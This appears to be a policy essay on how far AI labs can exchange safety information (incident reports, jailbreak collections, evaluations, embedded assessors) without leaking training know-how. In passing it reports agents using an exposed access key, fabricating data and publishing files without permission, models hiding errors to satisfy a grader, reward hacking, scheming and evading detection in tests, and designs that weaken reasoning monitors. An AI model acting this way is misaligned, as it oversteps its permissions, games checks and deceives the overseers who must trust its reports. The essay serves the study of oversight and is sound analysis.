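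A rival can learn a little more from more detailed accounts. Mint describes two OpenAI agents that got results by improper means. One, during training, used an exposed access key to look for historical data and made the data up when that failed. The other put files on the internet without permission so it could cite them in its answer. A rival could infer that OpenAI gives agents research tasks with internet access and probably rewards answers that cite sources, but other labs probably do the same. OpenAI also said that agents increasingly run its experimental training and sometimes message staff about bugs without being explicitly told to. That is probably more useful to a rival because it concerns how OpenAI organises its research.

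Explanations of what causes a problem could reveal the most know-how. Suppose a lab finds that its model hides errors because the program that grades its work gives full marks to any output without an error message. Telling other labs takes one sentence and might prevent an accident, but it would also help them train a better coding model, since a model that hides its errors writes worse code. A training fault is often both a safety problem and a quality problem, and then a lab can't explain how it fixed one without helping its rivals fix the other.

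Labs withhold such details mostly by redacting them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices with Redwood Research. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, Reuters reported in October 2026. The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted that they had drafted and redacted the report partly with the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in mind. Information missing from an incident report is therefore not always a trade secret.

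The law does little to make labs pass on what they learn. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that Californian officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require developers to share lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends that the rules require this, and that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training. If governments agree, labs will write down more of the details that reveal their know-how.

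### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The main formal channel between rival labs is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three categories of information the agreement covers.

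| Category | Examples | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data | Where the other lab's safeguards are weak |
| Threats | Attackers, their methods, signs of an attack | Who is attacking the other lab and how it notices |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities relevant to biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control | How strong the other lab's models are in those fields |

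A lab can share all of this without describing how it built its model. The third category is the most useful to a competitor, though it shows only that something can be done.

Sharing is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. According to a later *Progress Update* from the Forum, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The last item could mean anything from a checklist to a training method. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check what it covers.

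OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also exchange information to detect distillation, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026). A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* adds that they do so through the Forum and that they share detection methods. Such a method shows how a lab watches its customers but not how it trained its models. A company that wanted to distil those models could use the method to avoid being caught.

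Competition law may matter here as much as secrecy, since companies that coordinate can face antitrust claims. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption covering information on loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. OpenAI says it doesn't need an exemption to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. The "loss of control" category could be broad, because explaining why a lab lost control of a model may involve explaining how it trained the model.

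### Evaluation methods and results

An evaluation consists of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a way of scoring what it does. The score alone reveals very little know-how. A rival can usually measure it directly once the model is on sale, but a score shared before then gives the rival some advance notice of how good the model will be.

How the lab ran the model is more revealing. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can, a process they call elicitation. They try different prompts, connect it to tools and sometimes train it a little further on similar tasks. A set-up that makes a model better at finding security holes in a test will probably also make it better at finding them in a product, so a full description of the method is partly a description of how to improve a model's performance.

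The tasks can be even more useful to a rival, because an evaluation with an automatic scorer can also be used for post-training. A rival that received a thousand difficult tasks with a reliable scorer could train on them the same week. This would also spoil the evaluation, because a model trained on the tasks may score well without being any safer. Labs therefore have good reason to keep their tasks private even from people they trust, especially when the tasks describe how to make a weapon.

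### Testing each other's models

A lab can let a rival test its model without disclosing any method. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, and each published its findings that August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the companies tested models that were already public and looked for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at deciding which instructions take priority and less good at resisting jailbreaks.

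Each tester saw more than a customer would, because both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model. Comparing this version with the ordinary product would show how much of the other lab's safety comes from training and how much from filters. That is mildly useful to a competitor, but any competent tester could discover much of it by trying to get past the filters.

Distillation is the larger worry, since the tester collects the other model's answers. But a safety test is small, perhaps 10,000 conversations, while Anthropic's accusation against the Chinese companies involved 16 million interactions, 1,600 times as many. The tester's questions also pass through the other lab's computers, and that lab could keep them and train its next model to give the answers the tester wants.

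Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in the same month over a possible breach of its terms of use. The two companies could evidently cooperate on testing while disagreeing about ordinary access.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on a more formal testing arrangement. According to Mint's summary, a legally binding agreement would give each company access to the other's commercial models and forbid it to keep data from the tests. That ban would address both distillation and leaked test questions, if each company can trust the other to comply.

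There is no sign that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the deal. Mint described the talks as continuing, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan writes for an investors' site and was not the original source of the story, but The Information's headline, which used the word "neared", fits his version better.

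The labs could avoid some of these problems by having someone else do the testing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the body would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and support testing before release. It would also write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李's Wallstreetcn article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

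In late September the companies were still considering candidates to run the body and hadn't decided whether it should test models itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes such coordination. If the body does test models, the labs won't hold each other's outputs and test questions, but the body will hold everyone's, and its staff will be attractive hires.

### Safety-training methods

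Methods for training a model to behave well involve more tacit know-how than anything described above, because they are part of the recipe for building the model. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

In 2017, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind wanted to teach systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. About 900 answers, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach the robot to do one. A second model learned to predict the person's choices by giving each clip a score:

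chance that the person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is about 73 per cent. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores.

Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original, which was over a hundred times larger. For the largest model, the extra training used under 2 per cent of the computing used for pretraining. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, at the end of 2022. The method became a standard part of commercial post-training, and anyone who had read the 2017 paper as safety research already knew the core of it.

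It is less clear how much the paper sped up its readers' work. Christiano argued in 2023 that simpler techniques worked nearly as well and that companies would have found some way to make their models useful. The paper also contained none of the tacit know-how used in the later operation, such as how to choose and instruct the people who compare answers. But it's hard to see how Christiano's team could have published the safety idea without the commercial one, because they were the same idea. A model that does what people want is both safer and easier to sell.

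More recent safety work may be easier to separate from the know-how that makes models capable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it has stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. OpenAI had trained models to read and reason about a short set of rules against covert action before acting. In a 2025 paper, the two organisations reported that the rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. The paper explains the method and gives the rules, so a rival can copy the training without learning how OpenAI made o3 good at mathematics.

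A lab withholds the rest of the recipe from such a paper, including the data, the order of the training stages and the effect on the model's other abilities. Companies might be more willing to include some of this if they shared it privately with a few labs. The commenter who wrote about the Forum suggests that they might be more willing to share safety research with other labs than to publish it, partly because the public-relations risk would be lower. But these few labs are also the best able to learn from anything disclosed by accident.

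Architecture, the design of the network, is a harder case. Mint describes a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers. An ordinary language model passes each token through its stack of layers once. With recurrent depth, a model can run 20 layers six times, which gives it 120 layers' worth of processing without adding parameters. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues published a small model of this kind, with 3.5 billion parameters. Its answers to reasoning problems improved as it repeated the processing more often.

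The same repetition can make a model harder to monitor. Labs monitor reasoning models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. When more of the reasoning happens inside the network, as numbers nobody knows how to read, the written reasoning may show less of what led to the answer.

Suppose a lab discovers that its monitoring fails once the model repeats the processing more than eight times. Other labs ought to know this, but they would also learn from the warning that the technique works in a large model, that the lab thinks it worth using, and roughly how many repeats the lab has tried. If the lab leaves out the architecture, it can warn only that some designs are harder to monitor, which everybody in the field already knows.

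### Assessors inside the lab

Outside tests are becoming less informative. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) warned that if future OpenAI models misbehaved much less in tests, that might only mean the models had learned to avoid detection. It said that ruling this out takes deep access to a lab's internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised employee-like access to outside assessors, who are called embedded evaluators.

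On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
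| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI says that, depending on the task, assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the researchers responsible (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). METR will have access to records of what the model did during the training run. Those records would show which tasks OpenAI sets and which tricks the model finds, which would be very useful to a competitor's post-training team.

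The assessors can also ask people why they did something, which is how the British physicists learned to build lasers. But they are worse placed to learn than a new employee, because they study how models misbehave and don't have to make one work. They will therefore pick up facts and explanations more easily than the judgement of a good research lead.

Critics think the access falls well short of the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI responds that assessors may ask to speak to others and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

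Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property and, in many cases, approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these terms come from the announcements.

Anthropic will give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may share nearly everything with them except user data, legal information and the architecture of the models. Withholding the architecture makes sense as protection, since it can contain ideas that one person could memorise. But an assessor who can't ask whether a model repeats its internal processing will have trouble judging how far to trust its written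 reasoning.

### Precautions for text and for people

The labs seem to worry most about where these assessors will work next. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The labs and the evaluators were discussing whether lab employees should watch the assessors at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. One of Reuters' sources said that evaluators may need information that labs regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

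According to the same report, both labs sought strict control as late as 5 October over what evaluators could publish, though by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some of them had moved on. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

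Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo has since accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused and explain how that limits its conclusions.

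Some of these precautions restrict what people write or keep, and others restrict the people themselves.

| Precaution | Restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting reports | Text | What the assessor remembers |
| Confirming employees' statements before publication | Text | What the assessor remembers |
| Deleting data after tests | Text | What the testers noticed |
| Working only in a secure room on site | Mostly text | What the assessor remembers |
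| Lab employees watching the assessors | People | Anything the assessors are allowed to see |
| Talking only to approved employees | People | Anything those employees say |
| Not working at two labs at once | People | Moving to the other lab later |
| Cool-off periods | People | Moving once the period ends |

Redacting a report protects a lab well against rivals who read it, but not against an assessor who remembers a small insight and later goes to work for a rival.

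Cool-off periods, which normally delay a move to a competitor, suit this problem fairly well. After a year, many of the individual methods an assessor remembered would be out of date or widely known. A year's delay would do less to protect longer-lasting knowledge, such as which lines of research a lab tried and abandoned. Long periods can also make it harder to recruit assessors, because people who can do this work are scarce and may refuse a contract that limits their next job.

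METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban on working at two labs at once applies to individuals, so METR can send different people to each. But those people are still colleagues who can't be expected to forget what they learned, and much of METR's value comes from comparing labs.

### Where rivals could work together

Labs could also choose to cooperate on subjects that involve less tacit know-how. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and co-authors, considers how countries might do this. It assesses each area of research by how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that methods for verifying another party's claims about its AI and shared protocols for working safely may be suitable areas.

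Their criteria fit the labs' exchanges reasonably well. Signs of an attack score well on all three criteria. A collection of jailbreaks doesn't advance anyone's capabilities, but it could do harm if it leaked. Tests for dangerous abilities may expose sensitive information. Research like Christiano's would have scored badly on the capabilities criterion if anyone had foreseen what it would lead to.

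Companies would have to interpret the criteria more strictly than governments, counting anything that saves a competitor time as "sensitive". A government may not mind if its rival's chatbot becomes more pleasant to use, but a competing lab does. On the other hand, the American labs are subject to the same courts and have less reason than hostile states to expect sabotage.

Bucknall and co-authors are concerned with research into verification methods, which two labs can develop together on a small public model that contains neither lab's secrets. Using a method to check a lab's claims about its own model, however, requires access to that lab's code and training data.

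## Does tacitness make written safety exchanges safe to send?

AI labs exchange safety information mostly as text, and laser builders learned very little from text alone. So a lab might hope to describe its safety problems to a rival in writing without revealing how it builds its models. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Much of a frontier lab's lead over its rivals is tacit craft.
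2. Tacit craft does not travel in text.
3. Safety documents are text.
4. Therefore safety documents leak little of the lead.

If sound, this argument would mean that labs can cooperate on safety at almost no commercial cost, but its conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. Suppose 90 per cent of a lab's lead is tacit and no document can convey any of it. The other 10 per cent can still be conveyed in writing, and a safety document might contain the most valuable part of it. The argument needs a stronger premise, that whatever part of the lead the documents describe is tacit.

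### How well the premises hold up

A lab's lead is partly tacit. Judgement about which experiments to run looks hard to write down, but most of what published training recipes leave out doesn't look hard to write down. Those who argue that tacitness makes written exchanges safe can add that a lead also consists of chips and money, which no document can transfer.

Skills that nobody can put into words almost by definition do not transfer through text. Know-how that people could write down but haven't is more likely to transfer, because safety work often leads someone to write it down. For example, an investigator who asks why a training run went wrong will record the engineers' explanations, including some that they had never put in a manual.

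A better defence of the premise is that people learn less from reading about experiments than from running them. A commenter on Buck and Anders's post argues that someone with passive access to all of a lab's internal information would still gain less than someone who could also run experiments there. This fits the evidence from lasers, but a rival lab runs experiments every day and can test what it reads within a week.

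A safety document is more than text when a lab attaches data, code or a set of test tasks. Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of what these attachments can reveal. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with crash and near-crash records, each at a different organisation. The interviewees thought outsiders could use the data to work out how a company defines a dangerous event, how it builds its machine-learning systems and where its cars tend to fail. One said that much of his company's data came from prototypes it had never released.

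These are the fears of a small sample of twelve insiders, not measured leaks. But the mechanism is credible, because engineers choose what to record and how to label it based on what their models need. An AI lab that sends a rival the full records of a misbehaving agent has the same problem. It can send a written summary instead, but that gives the rival less to work with.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

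A lab's most valuable knowledge may be compact rather than tacit. If Amodei is right that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, tacitness hardly protects them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who had obtained the core of the method before its publication could have made every language model they trained afterwards easier to use, though the method alone would not have given them a working model. It began as safety research, so a safety exchange could easily have included it.

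The best reply is that a lab can warn a rival about a jailbreak without mentioning its training methods. This is true of most warnings, but the lab is then relying on careful editing for protection, not on tacitness.

An editor also has to recognise what is valuable, which is hard when the lab itself isn't sure what makes its models good. The safety report for Google's Gemini 4 included what looked like a passing remark about training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The remark surprised writers at Redwood Research, who could not tell whether Google DeepMind had done this training intentionally. So expert readers can learn something about a lab's training from a single remark, though not necessarily how or why the lab does it.

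Labs act as if competitors can use what they publish, despite tacitness. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post about unpublished safety work, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The company would gain little from the delay if competitors couldn't use what they read. But former researchers also said it had become reluctant to publish results that made its models look worse than rivals', so keeping useful knowledge from competitors may not have been its only motive for withholding papers.

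The post suggests that labs may also keep fixes for reward hacking to themselves. A model that reward hacks earns high marks in training without doing the task properly, so a fix makes it more useful as well as safer. The post also says that most unpublished safety research probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time.

### Readers who already know most of it

How ambiguous a document is depends on who reads it, and engineers at rival labs are unusually well placed to understand each other's documents. Many of the companies in the alliance surveys were learning something outside their own field. In the Indonesian replication, for example, the largest group were trading and distribution firms. Engineers at frontier labs, by contrast, have studied the same subjects, use much of the same software, and in some cases used to work together. An engineer who reads "the usual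 learning-rate schedule" in a rival lab's report may know which schedule it means because they helped design it.

Contracts do little to prevent this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may stop a researcher from disclosing particular facts, but not from taking tacit expertise to the next job. It cites as evidence of mobility that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. That figure shows movement across borders, but not between the few labs that would exchange safety information.

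*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of readers who are capable enough to apply a piece of research but not capable enough to discover it themselves. The paper is about people who might misuse published AI research, but the reasoning applies to competitors too. A rival lab that hears everything through former colleagues gains little from a document, however well it can read it, because it would soon have learned most of the contents anyway.

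This reply works for an item that is already common gossip among the labs, but not for something like OpenAI's early work on reasoning models, which the company kept secret for most of a year.

### News without a recipe

A rival can also gain from learning whether a method works, even if it doesn't learn how to carry it out. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for solving a problem, exactly one will work, and each takes two weeks to test. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 tests on average, or 11 weeks. If another lab's report rules out four of the ideas, the average falls to 3.5 tests, or 7 weeks. If the lab learns from the report which idea works, it needs only one test, which saves 9 weeks on average.

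American officials disagreed in the late 1940s about which atomic secrets most needed protecting. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, quoting the historian Michael Gordin, reports that Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the atomic bomb project, cared most about protecting the most technical secrets, while his opponents stressed how much time a rival would save by knowing the general outline. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but its spies had supplied technical details as well as the general outline, so the test did not settle who was right.

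A defender of the argument can reply that news of success gets out anyway, because a lab with a better model will sell it. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Competitors who learn of a new capability from a safety warning would therefore often have learned of it within a few months without the warning.

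This reply doesn't cover failures, since product launches don't show other labs which ideas didn't work. If a lab reports that it tried three ways to stop a model hiding its errors and that two of them made the model worse at coding, other labs can skip those two. Saving them that work is part of the purpose of a safety exchange, but it also saves them time on their coding models.

### A formula for leakage

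The objections each concern a different quantity, and a simple formula puts these together:

expected leakage = sum, over all items sent, of (value × share text carries × chance the reader would not soon learn it anyway × reader's ability to use it)

Tacitness affects only how much of an item text can carry. A lab that relies on tacitness alone to judge whether a written exchange is safe to send ignores three other factors: what the whole item would be worth to the rival, and two that resemble what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession (whether the rival would get the knowledge anyway) and the capacity to absorb and apply research.

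All the numbers in this example are invented. Value is the weeks of work the item would save the rival's research team, and the other three columns are fractions between 0 and 1.

| Item | Value | Share text carries | Chance of not learning it soon | Ability to use it | Expected leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Evaluation method | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
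| Short training fix | 50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Total | | | | | 18.99 |

The training fix makes up about 95 per cent of the total. The lab would have to send 200 incident reports like this one to give away as much as it does by sending the fix. So an exchange may be harmful even if most of the documents in it are harmless. A single document can also contain both items, such as an incident report that explains the fix in its last paragraph.

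The next table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Change | Leakage from the fix | Total | Fix as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18.99 | 95% |
| Fix is worth 10 weeks, not 50 | 3.6 | 4.59 | 78% |
| Text carries only a tenth of the fix | 2.25 | 3.24 | 69% |
| Rival has a 90% chance of soon learning the fix anyway | 3.6 | 4.59 | 78% |
| Rival's ability to use any item is 0.1 | 2 | 2.11 | 95% |
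| The first three changes together | 0.09 | 1.08 | 8% |
| Lab leaves the fix out | 0 | 0.99 | 0% |

The fix accounts for at least two-thirds of the total leak under every single change in the table except leaving it out. It would leak less than the other two items combined only if text carried less than about 4 per cent of it, and it's hard to see how a fix that takes one sentence to explain could be that tacit. If the rival is worse at using all three items by the same proportion, the total falls but the shares stay the same.

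The result depends heavily on the invented value of 50. The largest of Yu and colleagues' step-by-step gains was 8 points out of 20, or 40 per cent, so real improvements may be spread more evenly. Still, a lab deciding what to send should probably spend most of its checking time on the few items that could be worth a lot.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula gives an average loss. In the example, there is an even chance that the rival would soon have learned the fix by itself. The lab therefore loses either none of its lead or 36 weeks of it, and a cautious lab may give more weight to the possible 36-week loss than to the 18-week average.

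The last two factors also tend to move in opposite directions, as the idea of a Goldilocks zone implies. The table below compares three hypothetical readers who receive the same fix.

| Reader | Chance of not learning it soon | Ability to use it | Expected leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with few chips | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Lab several months behind | 0.7 | 0.7 | 19.6 |
| Lab level with the sender | 0.2 | 0.95 | 7.6 |

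The lab several months behind gains the most. But if the sender has kept the fix unusually quiet, the level lab's chance of not learning it soon might be 0.9, and leakage to that lab rises to about 34. The start-up's low figure is also a little misleading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that somebody who can't use a stolen insight can sell it or pass it to somebody who can, and a start-up's engineer might pass on an insight by taking a new job.

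Labs could also abuse the discount for what a rival would soon learn anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers not to justify a publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum could reason that a rival would hear of a method from one of the other four. They might then all send it, although none of them would have done so without the discount.

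When two labs share with each other, what each receives partly offsets what it loses by sharing. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish research that advances everyone's capabilities from research that helps one rival catch up. If two labs swap fixes of similar value, neither gains on the other, but both pull ahead of everyone else and AI as a whole advances a little faster. Companies may not mind the speedup, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants the exchange to reduce the risks of fast progress.

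Finally, adding up the value of the items works only if each is worth the same with or without the others. A remark about training in one report may be useless to the recipient until a later report explains the problem it solved. Together, the reports may then be worth much more than the sum of their separate values, and a lab that checks each document separately won't notice.

### Harmless and of little use

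Much safety knowledge is also craft, such as choosing what to monitor, judging whether an odd result matters, and telling a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that has learned to hide its misbehavior. If text carries little of the craft of training strong models, we should expect it to carry little of this craft too. The same formula gives the benefit of an exchange if value now means value to the reader's safety, so a low share carried by text reduces both totals. When tacitness protects the sender more fully, the reader is therefore likely to learn less about safety.

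Crash reporting for self-driving cars shows a similar pattern. American companies have to report crashes on written forms, and Sandhaus and colleagues say the resulting public data often lack the detail that engineers need to design safer cars. Richer recordings would help, but companies fear that sharing them would expose their designs. None of the twelve people interviewed for the study reported using outside safety-critical data for design. The parallel is imperfect because the reports lack detail mainly because the forms have too few questions, not because engineers can't put the answers into words.

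AI labs often don't send each other the details that would help most. Buck and Anders say that very little is public about how the frontier companies implement character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. If a lab wrote only that it "combines character training with other post-training", the document would be harmless, but another lab could do almost nothing with it, just as the Glasgow physicists could have done little with an instruction to clamp the sapphire carefully.

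A lab can make up for this by sending people, but that reopens the problem of leakage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitoring practice would save a rival's safety team 20 weeks of work. A document would convey a tenth of that, or 2 weeks, while a month working beside the team that developed the practice would convey six tenths, or 12 weeks. That team also knows training craft that would save the rival 60 weeks. The document would reveal a fiftieth of it, or 1.2 weeks, and the month together would reveal a fifth, or 12 weeks. Sending people would therefore transfer six times as much of the safety practice as the document, but leak ten times as much training craft.

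Which lab's staff travel may affect what know-how leaks. If the rival's engineers visit the sender's office, they see its screens and meet its staff. If one of the sender's monitoring experts visits the rival instead, she can watch the rival's engineers work and correct them, as the Russian physicist did in Glasgow, and the sender's know-how leaks only through what she says. But she also sees how the rival works, so the rival has to trust her.

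Sandhaus and colleagues suggest another workaround, in which car companies build a shared virtual platform containing dangerous road situations. Each company could then learn from the others' hard cases without seeing the models that handled them. AI labs could similarly share a simulated office in which agents have chances to misbehave. That would pass on some experience of what goes wrong, but not the skill of fixing it. The designers would also have to make sure the simulation wasn't a good training environment.

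### When a warning helps without leaking

Tacitness limits both benefit and leakage only when an exchange conveys know-how. Much of what makes a warning useful is plain fact, which is easy to convey in writing. If a lab tells its rivals which accounts attackers are using, they can block those accounts the same day. The warning can help them without leaking the sender's know-how because the useful information is about the attackers.

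A warning is only useful if the reader can do something about the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software faults, which programmers can often fix within weeks and distribute over the internet, with a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. His method let someone with one ordinary key work out the key that opened every door in the building, and he knew of no simple remedy short of giving up master keys. Telling a rival that its test environment may let agents reach the internet is like reporting a software fault, because a competent engineer can close the gap. Telling a rival that a popular network design makes reasoning harder to monitor may be more like reporting the master-key flaw.

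Bucknall and colleagues describe a successful exchange between much worse enemies than AI labs. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and both sides benefited from fewer accidents. The exchange was safe because the early devices were simple enough to explain in writing without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. This suggests that labs should look for safety measures that they can easily explain without describing the model, rather than for tacit ones.

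Test results can also be useful without revealing much, especially if the parties agree in advance how detailed they will be. The Open Skies Treaty allowed countries to fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of a fixed resolution. Two labs could likewise agree to exchange the rate at which their models attempt to deceive a tester, but not the transcripts or the test method. Withholding that detail would lose some of the benefit, because a reader who doesn't know the method can't tell whether a low rate means a safe model or a weak test.

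The following table gives rough judgements of how the two sides compare.

| Item | Help to the reader's safety | Leakage of training craft |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack | High | Almost none |
| Warning that a test environment isn't sealed | High | Low |
| Test results without the method | Moderate | Low |
| Written advice on monitoring agents | Low | Low |
| A month beside the monitoring team | High | Moderate to high |
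| The exact change that cured a training fault | High | High |

The training fix is the difficult case, but a lab can choose how much detail to send. For the model that hid its errors because of a faulty grading program, the lab could warn rivals only that models trained on coding tasks may hide errors, advise them to check their grading programs, or describe the exact change it made. Leaving out the exact change protects almost nothing, because an expert needs little more than the advice about grading programs. The general warning leaks less, and a rival that already tests for hidden errors could still make good use of it.

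The lab could also send the vague warning immediately and the fix six months later, by which time its rivals would probably have found the fix themselves. Until then, they would know that their models might be hiding errors, but some would not know how to stop it.
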